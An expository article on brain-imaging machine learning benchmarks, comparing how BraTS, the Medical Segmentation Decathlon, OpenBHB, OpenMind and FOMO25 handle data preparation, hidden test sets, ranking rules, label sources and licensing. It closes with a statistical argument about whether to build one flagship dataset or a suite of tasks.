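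When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order at the top, a problem Hardt also describes. Suppose model A comes first on two tasks and second on a third, while model B comes second, second and first. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Two weak models then enter, finishing below both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A falls to fourth on that task, so its average rank becomes 2 and B takes the lead, although neither model's scores have changed. If organisers publish every model's score on every task, a hospital can ignore the average and look at the tasks closest to its own.

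## Medical and brain-imaging benchmarks built on this model

Medical researchers were running competitions on shared scans before Cityscapes existed, including ADHD-200 in 2011 and BraTS, the brain tumour challenge, in 2012. Even so, purpose-built benchmarks are rare in brain imaging, according to *Recommendations for machine learning benchmarks in neuroimaging* (Leenings, Winter and colleagues, 2022). More groups are publishing open datasets, but few design one for comparing methods. The paper draws on the history of benchmarks in computer science and biomedical imaging, and proposes a shared platform where researchers from several disciplines would work on the main prediction problems of neuroimaging and psychiatry.

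ImageNet's organisers ranked entries by a single error rate. Leenings and colleagues want benchmarks to assess explainability, robustness, uncertainty, computing requirements and code quality as well. Some of these are easy to measure, since organisers can time a model on a standard machine, test it on scans from new hospitals, and measure its calibration. Explainability is harder to measure. A model can produce a map of the brain regions behind its prediction, but if nobody knows which regions matter, there is no correct map to compare it with. Code quality needs a reviewer's judgement.

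Combining all of these into one ranking would bring back the problem of averaged ranks, where a tiny gain on one measure cancels a large loss on another. A fixed limit is simpler for some of them. FOMO25 (2025), a brain MRI challenge, allows each model 120 seconds per case on a specified graphics processor. Models that exceed the limit can't enter, and finishing sooner earns no extra credit.

### BraTS: shared scans and hidden tests

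BraTS is the closest medical relative of Cityscapes. Entrants get four MRI scans of each patient's head, including one taken after an injection of a contrast agent, and outline three nested regions. The smallest is the enhancing tumour, which brightens after the injection. The tumour core adds dead tissue, and the whole tumour adds the surrounding swelling and invaded tissue. The tenth edition is the subject of Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues (2021), in *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification*, who also give the number of cases in each earlier one:

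| Year | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 35 | none | 15 |
| 2014 | 200 | none | 38 |
| 2017 | 285 | 46 | 146 |
| 2020 | 369 | 125 | 166 |
| 2021 | 1,251 | 219 | 570 |

If Dice scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.2, roughly as in recent entries, an average over 15 patients has a margin of error of 0.10, compared with 0.016 for 570 patients, so the early rankings were unreliable.

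Scores from different years aren't directly comparable either, because the data changed. The 2012 edition mixed real scans with synthetic ones and started with only two tissue labels, according to *Advancing Precision*, a review of the BraTS datasets. From 2014 to 2016 the data included patients who had already had surgery. In 2017 neuroradiologists reviewed the public collections used in the challenge and removed those patients.

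The BraTS organisers do far more preprocessing than the Cityscapes team did. They align each patient's four scans to a common template, resample them to one-millimetre voxels and remove the skull from the images, partly so that nobody can reconstruct the patient's face. They publish the software so that hospitals can process their own scans the same way.

The 2016 contest showed why uniform preparation matters. The training scans were registered and skull-stripped, but the test set accidentally included some that were unprocessed or partly processed, according to *A deep learning model integrating FCNNs and CRFs for brain tumor segmentation* (2017), a paper by one competing team. To avoid false alarms in the leftover tissue, that team drew boxes around the tumours by hand. It came first of 19 teams in one part of the contest, so a ranking meant for automatic methods partly reflected manual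 work.

BraTS data preparation is fixed only within each edition. The 2023 challenge on African patients kept the 2017–2022 pipeline (*The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023*, 2023). According to *The 2024 Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* (2024), the organisers switched to a different template for previously treated patients, and several hospitals used similar pipelines of their own.

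BraTS is stricter than Cityscapes, which withholds only the test labels. In BraTS 2021, entrants never received the test scans and instead submitted their methods in containers. They received the validation scans without labels and could submit predictions for them repeatedly. The organisers also banned outside training data and pretrained models from the ranking, but entrants could use extra data in their papers if they also reported the result without it.

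Withholding the test sets protects the ranking but makes it harder for later researchers to compare their models with the entries. *A unified FLAIR hyperintensity segmentation model for various CNS tumor types* (2025) had no access to the BraTS test sets, so it compared its model with the best entries using the public validation leaderboards, where entrants could improve their scores by resubmitting.

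The ranking rule is weaker than the data rules. In 2020 the organisers ranked the teams for every combination of 166 patients, three regions and two metrics, then averaged each team's 996 ranks. They also ran permutation tests between every pair of teams, which few challenges did. But Maier-Hein and colleagues found that ranking on each patient before averaging gives less stable winners than averaging the scores first.

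The 2025 challenge on brain metastases adds up each team's ranks on Dice, sensitivity, specificity, precision and a boundary metric, according to *Analysis of the MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation – Metastases (BraTS-METS) 2025 Lighthouse Challenge* (2025). If the organisers calculate sensitivity and precision per voxel, Dice is their harmonic mean, so the sum counts overlap more than once.

### Where the BraTS labels come from

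Experts outlined the tumours by hand in the first two editions of the BraTS brain tumour segmentation challenge. For 2014 to 2016, the organisers combined the outputs of algorithms that had done well in earlier editions. In 2021 they combined the outputs of three algorithms, including nnU-Net, and volunteer neuroradiologists corrected the result. Two senior neuroradiologists then approved each outline or sent it back for further correction.

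Having annotators start from a model's outline saves time, but it may favour similar models. An annotator who sees a plausible edge will probably leave it alone, even if they would have drawn it a few voxels further out. An entrant whose network makes the same choice then scores slightly higher, much as ImageNet models gained by learning which of several correct labels the dataset tended to use. nnU-Net won the 2020 challenge, and an extended version of it won in 2021. It also performs well on many other datasets, so the labels can't explain its success, but they could affect the small score differences between the top entries. Baid and colleagues also acknowledge that each 2021 case had only one annotator, so the disagreement between annotators is unknown.

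To collect better evidence, the organisers of the 2025 edition had each neuroradiologist outline the scans from scratch twice, a week apart, and then correct an nnU-Net outline twice, also a week apart. *Training the next generation of physicians for artificial intelligence-assisted clinical neuroradiology* (2025) explains that the gaps were meant to keep annotators from remembering the images. The design can separate an annotator's ordinary inconsistency from the influence of the model's outline.

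BraTS 2021 also had a classification task on Kaggle, where entrants used scans to predict whether a tumour had a chemical change in the MGMT gene that makes chemotherapy more likely to work. The winner's AUROC was about 0.62. The scans may not contain the information needed to make this prediction. The labels are also unreliable because hospitals used different laboratory methods with different cut-offs (10% methylation for one, 2% for another that measured it differently), so the same tumour could have been positive at one hospital and negative at another. The dataset had the size and fixed preparation that people credit for ImageNet's success, but these did not lead to accurate predictions.

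### New kinds of patient in BraTS

Since 2023 BraTS has been a family of challenges covering different tumours and populations. One of them, BraTS-GoAT, tests whether a single model can handle several kinds of tumour. In *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026*, Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues (2026) trained a standard nnU-Net on data from 1,351 patients with three types of tumour. The validation set had 451 patients, including two groups that were missing from the training data: people with glioma in sub-Saharan Africa, and children.

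Mean Dice was 0.906 on held-out training patients and 0.831 on the validation set, a drop of 0.075 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.098). The kind of patient affected the score much more than the team's changes to the model did. Averaging five networks instead of using one raised the validation score from 0.8310 to 0.8315, and a larger network scored 0.828.

Outsiders cannot tell which patients caused the drop, because the organisers hide both the labels and each patient's group. A different mix of easy and hard cases could explain some of the drop. Among the held-out training patients, the worst tenth of results had a median enhancing tumour volume of about 1 millilitre, against 19 for the rest, so scores would be lower on a validation set with more small tumours even if it included no new populations. The organisers could settle this after the challenge by publishing each entry's score for each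 group, which would reveal almost nothing about individual labels.

### The Decathlon: one method, ten tasks

The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, held in 2018, used ten tasks covering a range of organs and diseases to test whether a method that does well on many tasks will also do well on one its developers have never seen. Entrants first worked on seven tasks, including brain tumours, the hippocampus, the heart and the liver. The organisers then released three more, and entrants had to run the same method on them without adjusting it by hand. Antonelli and colleagues published the results in 2022.

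nnU-Net won both phases. The organisers had converted the scans to a common format but left most other preparation to the entrants, which gave its self-adjusting rules room to work.

The Decathlon kept the fixed split and hidden labels of Cityscapes, but its ten tasks vary widely in size. They have 2,633 scans in total, from 750 for brain tumours to 30 for the heart, and only ten of the heart scans are for testing. The organisers ranked teams by how many rivals they beat by a statistically significant margin on each task, so a tiny lead on the heart task usually earned no credit. This rule is sensible for small test sets, although a significance test on ten patients will also miss many real differences.

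### OpenBHB: a penalty for recognising the scanner

OpenBHB, released in 2022 by researchers at the French imaging centre NeuroSpin, has more than 5,000 T1-weighted scans of healthy people from ten studies and over 60 sites. The task is to predict a person's age from a scan. The organisers ran every scan through the same software and released three versions: a lightly processed image, a map of grey matter volume, and measurements of the cortical surface. Entrants can choose among them, which avoids much of the argument over fixed preprocessing.

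The unusual part is the scoring. The hidden test data includes people from sites that supplied no training data. The organisers also take the model's internal description of each scan and train a simple classifier to guess the site from it. The final score, where lower is better, is

$$L = \text{BAcc}^{\,0.3} \times \text{MAE}_{\text{new}}$$

BAcc is the classifier's balanced accuracy at identifying the site, and MAE is the average age error in years at the new sites. Halving the site accuracy multiplies the score by 0.5 to the power 0.3, or 0.81, which has the same effect as a 19% cut in the age error.

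Barbano and colleagues (2023) report these results in *Contrastive Learning for Regression in Multi-Site Brain Age Prediction*. The first three networks had ordinary training, and the last used a loss that groups people of similar age.

| Network | Error at known sites (years) | Site accuracy | Error at new sites (years) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.55 | 8.0% | 7.13 | 3.34 |
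| ResNet-18 | 2.67 | 6.7% | 4.18 | 1.86 |
| AlexNet | 2.72 | 8.3% | 4.66 | 2.21 |
| ResNet-18, contrastive loss | 2.55 | 5.1% | 3.76 | 1.54 |

DenseNet matched the best entry at known sites but was by far the worst at new sites, with an error of more than seven years. Of the results in the table, this is the strongest reason to hold out whole sites for testing.

The case for the site penalty is weaker. Site was about equally easy to identify from DenseNet and AlexNet, yet only one of them failed badly at new sites, so site accuracy did not predict the failure. This agrees with Luu and Tuchinov's comparison of site recognition with performance on new datasets.

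The penalty can also be unfair. Studies recruit different age groups, so even a perfect age estimate contains some information about the site. The error at new sites already measures what hospitals care about, so a benchmark could rank models by that error and report site accuracy alongside it.

### OpenMind: one test for many pretraining methods

The next two collections address the shortage of labels. Their scans are for pretraining, and a much smaller set of labelled scans is then used to measure how useful the pretraining was.

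OpenMind, from the German Cancer Research Center, has 114,570 three-dimensional volumes gathered from public neuroimaging studies. Its developers argued that nobody could tell which pretraining method was best, because every paper used its own scans, network and test. They ran the main pretraining methods on the same data, with the same convolutional network and transformer, and tested the resulting networks on the same labelled datasets. Some of the pretrained networks beat a strong nnU-Net trained from scratch, and methods that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of a scan did best at segmentation.

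The test datasets have public labels, so later researchers can tune their methods to them. OpenMind's fairness depends on one team having run everything under the same conditions, as Isensee and colleagues did when they compared segmentation networks.

The release also lets researchers check how defacing affects pretraining. Many public scans have the face blurred or cut away, and a network that learns by reconstruction might spend part of its training learning to reproduce these alterations. The OpenMind team marked the altered areas and had the network ignore them. Average Dice over 12 segmentation datasets rose from 70.9% to 71.3% for one method and from 70.4% to 70.5% for another, so defacing seems to do very little harm to this kind of pretraining.

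### FOMO60K and the FOMO25 challenge

FOMO60K has 60,529 scans of 11,187 people from 16 public sources. It was the first release of a collection that has since grown into FOMO260K. *A large-scale heterogeneous 3D magnetic resonance brain imaging dataset for self-supervised learning* calls its preprocessing minimal, while the FOMO25 page describes the same data as skull-stripped, reoriented and co-registered.

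The two descriptions are mostly compatible. The team did little preprocessing compared with BraTS. It put every scan in the same orientation and aligned the scans from each session to the sharpest one, but did not align them to a common template, correct the bias field or normalise the brightness.

Only part of the collection is skull-stripped. The team removed the skull where the original owners had neither stripped nor defaced the scans, or where facial features were still visible. In the released data, eight sources have no skull, and the other eight, with 26,745 scans or 44% of the total, have a skull but no face. A network pretrained on the data will probably learn to distinguish the two groups. The collection also includes both BraTS and the Decathlon's brain scans, which came from earlier editions of BraTS, so some patients probably appear twice under different codes.

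FOMO25, held with the 2025 MICCAI conference, used this collection for a competition with three tasks:

| Task | Labelled cases for adapting the model | Validation cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a brain infarct (tissue killed by a stroke) | 21 | 80 | 320 |
| Outlining a meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining) | 23 | 40 | 160 |
| Predicting age | 200 | 200 | 800 |

(Elsewhere the challenge's page gives 25 and 132 cases for the meningioma task.)

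The labelled sets are deliberately small because a hospital with a new question may have only 20 examples. The organisers took the labelled cases for adaptation from India for the first two tasks and from Boston for the third, but took all the test cases from Danish hospitals, which used a wider range of scanners. Cityscapes tested on new cities with the same camera, whereas FOMO25 changes the country, the patients and the machines together. A low score can't be traced to any one of these changes, but a high score is more convincing.

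Entrants submitted containers to one of two tracks. One track allowed only FOMO60K for pretraining, so that it compared methods. The other compared finished models and allowed any data, including private scans. PASCAL VOC used the same division. An entrant who skipped a task got the worst possible rank on it, so teams could no longer benefit from leaving out bad results, as they could in older challenges.

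The scoring has some weak points. Models are ranked by the average of a task's metrics, but for age these are the error in years, where lower is better, and a correlation, where higher is better. They need some conversion before they can be averaged, and the published rule does not specify one. The infarct test is also fairly small. If half of its 320 patients have an infarct, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, so several of the leading models could easily be tied. Because models are adapted on only 21 labelled cases, their scores may also depend a lot on which 21 were used. Repeating the adaptation with several different small sets would have shown how much.

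### What each benchmark kept

| Benchmark | Preparation by organisers | Hidden from entrants | Test beyond the training sources | Access to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Light | Test labels | New cities, same camera | Free after registration |
| BraTS 2021 | Heavy, one version | Test scans and labels | An extra group of patients from elsewhere | Free after registration |
| Decathlon | Light | Test labels | New organs and diseases | Free download |
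| OpenBHB | Three versions | Test scans and labels | New sites | Free download |
| OpenMind | Light | Nothing | Other public datasets | Free download |
| FOMO25 | Light, mixed skull removal | Test scans and labels | Hospitals in another country | Free after accepting an agreement |

Nearly all the medical benchmarks kept the hidden test set, and most of those run as competitions hide more than Cityscapes did. They differ most in how much they prepare the data. Heavy preparation suits BraTS, which has compared how well networks outline tumours, but it would have defeated the purpose of the Decathlon. None of the medical benchmarks copied the Cityscapes practice of balancing the test set by place and season and then checking the balance with a trained network, though doing the same for scanners and hospitals would take little effort.

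### Access and licences

The last column matters because access rules affect who takes part. ImageNet and Cityscapes require registration and allow only non-commercial use, so they are not open in the strict legal sense. But registration is quick and the same for everyone, so a student with a graphics card could start within days. Medical data is often much harder to get. The FOMO60K paper names ADNI and UK Biobank among the collections where researchers may need a formal application, a data use agreement and approval from their own institution. A benchmark with these barriers loses the kind of people who made ImageNet competitive, most of whom were not specialists in what the pictures showed.

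The best evidence on how medical benchmarks handle this is *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025). It audits 249 challenges held between 2018 and 2023, with 458 tasks (its methods section gives 241 challenges). Two people independently checked each challenge, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

It found that 81% of the datasets were publicly available, but 38% required registration and 20% required the organisers' approval. For 8% of tasks, a licence existed but the data were no longer available, for example because a platform had shut down. Only 31% of challenges accepted submissions after the official end, which matters because later researchers can't use a hidden test set if nobody is running the server.

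Licensing was worse, with some inconsistency in 80% of the 398 tasks whose terms were clear enough to judge. For 20% of tasks, different sources gave different licences for the same data. Another 16% had no licence that could be found, which by default means that nobody may reuse the data. A further 18% had a clause forbidding derivative works, and lawyers have not settled whether a trained model is one. The audit counts registration under a restrictive licence as a borderline practice, which would also apply to ImageNet and Cityscapes and suggests reading the 80% with some care. The conflicting and missing licences are the serious problem, because they may lead a company or a cautious university to avoid the data.

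Many organisers also left out what a reader needs to judge the comparison:

| Not described, or not sufficiently | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the data was split | 81% |
| Disagreement between annotators | 74% |
| Criteria for including patients | 50% |
| Scanner or other device | 43% |
| Patients' diagnosis, disease status or treatment | 40% |

Without the first and fourth of these, nobody can check for leakage between patients or for a scanner that gives away the diagnosis.

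70% of tasks used data from the United States, 16% from China and 13% from Germany. Only 1.0% used data from Africa and 1.3% from South America. Reinke and colleagues found that North America is overrepresented about 16-fold relative to its share of world population. Population is a demanding standard because countries with few scanners have few scans to share, but it is the right one for judging whom the resulting models will work for. The BraTS-GoAT result shows that this question matters.

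The typical task used data from one centre and two devices. MRI appeared in 35% of tasks and the brain in 30%, far more than their share of clinical work, probably because public brain scans are easy to obtain.

The median test set grew to 102 cases, from 20 in the survey of challenges up to 2016. Participants submitted algorithms instead of predictions in 75% of tasks in 2023, up from a minority before 2021.

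### One large dataset or many small ones

ImageNet and Cityscapes were single large datasets that a whole field worked on for years. Medical imaging has mostly used many smaller, shorter-lived challenges instead. In the audit, 71% of challenges were new and only 6% had reached a fifth edition. The median challenge had 12 teams.

*Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open medical datasets released since 2000 and found 591 three-dimensional ones, with about 1.24 million volumes. The MRI part has 231 datasets and roughly 524,000 volumes, more than a fifth of which come from OpenMind.

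Tang, Deng and colleagues propose merging small datasets that share a scan type or a task, after standardizing their descriptions and labels. They warn against merging datasets indiscriminately, because brain scans, lung scans and a few common scan types would dominate the result. Merging is a reasonable way to get pretraining data, but it is riskier for a benchmark because public collections overlap. Many BraTS 2021 patients came from older public archives, the Decathlon's brain scans came from BraTS, and FOMO60K includes both. If a model is pretrained on a merged collection and tested on BraTS, its pretraining data may include the test patients.

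Should a field with limited money put its patients into one flagship benchmark or spread them over a suite of tasks? Suppose a new method's true advantage over an old one varies between tasks with standard deviation τ, and the measured advantage varies between patients within a task with standard deviation σ. With *T* tasks of *n* patients each, the standard error of the average advantage, as an estimate for tasks in general, is

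$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Tn}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 test patients, with standard deviations of 1.5 Dice points between tasks (τ) and 10 points between patients within a task (σ). Using all the patients for one task gives a standard error of 1.53 points, nearly all of it from variation between tasks. Splitting them evenly across ten tasks reduces it to 0.57. For comparing methods only on outlining brain tumours, however, a single brain tumour dataset with all 1,000 patients has a standard error of 0.32 points, compared with 1.0 for the one brain tumour task in the ten-task suite.

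A suite of datasets is better for choosing a general method, while a single flagship benchmark is better for choosing a tool for one disease. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon is good evidence for the first point, because its winner, nnU-Net, went on to do well on many datasets outside the contest.

A flagship benchmark has practical advantages that the formula leaves out. Experts can spend years improving its labels, as they have with BraTS, and entrants learn its quirks and stop making beginners' mistakes. Its organisers can afford a proper evaluation server. But it also becomes less useful for comparing methods over time. After years of work on its labels, BraTS could barely distinguish between the methods that Isensee and colleagues compared.

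A suite of tasks lasts longer than a single-task benchmark because organisers can replace a task when it becomes too easy. But someone has to decide how to combine the results, and tasks with few test cases limit the suite's reliability. The median segmentation task in the audit had 72 test cases. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for comparing two methods is 2.3 points, which is larger than the gain reported for most new methods.

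BraTS has been moving towards a middle course between single-disease challenges and a suite. It now runs separate challenges for gliomas before and after treatment, meningiomas, metastases, tumours in children and tumours in African patients, and most of them use similar scans, labels and software. *BraTS orchestrator* (2025) describes a package that lets hospitals run algorithms from seven of the segmentation tasks. A group that enters every challenge gets something like a suite, while a hospital that treats only meningiomas can look at one ranking. This took more than ten years and hundreds of volunteer neuroradiologists, which a new benchmark for epilepsy or depression, for example, can't count on. If its organisers can collect a few hundred test patients, they would do better to join an existing suite than to start another challenge that attracts 12 teams and is never repeated.
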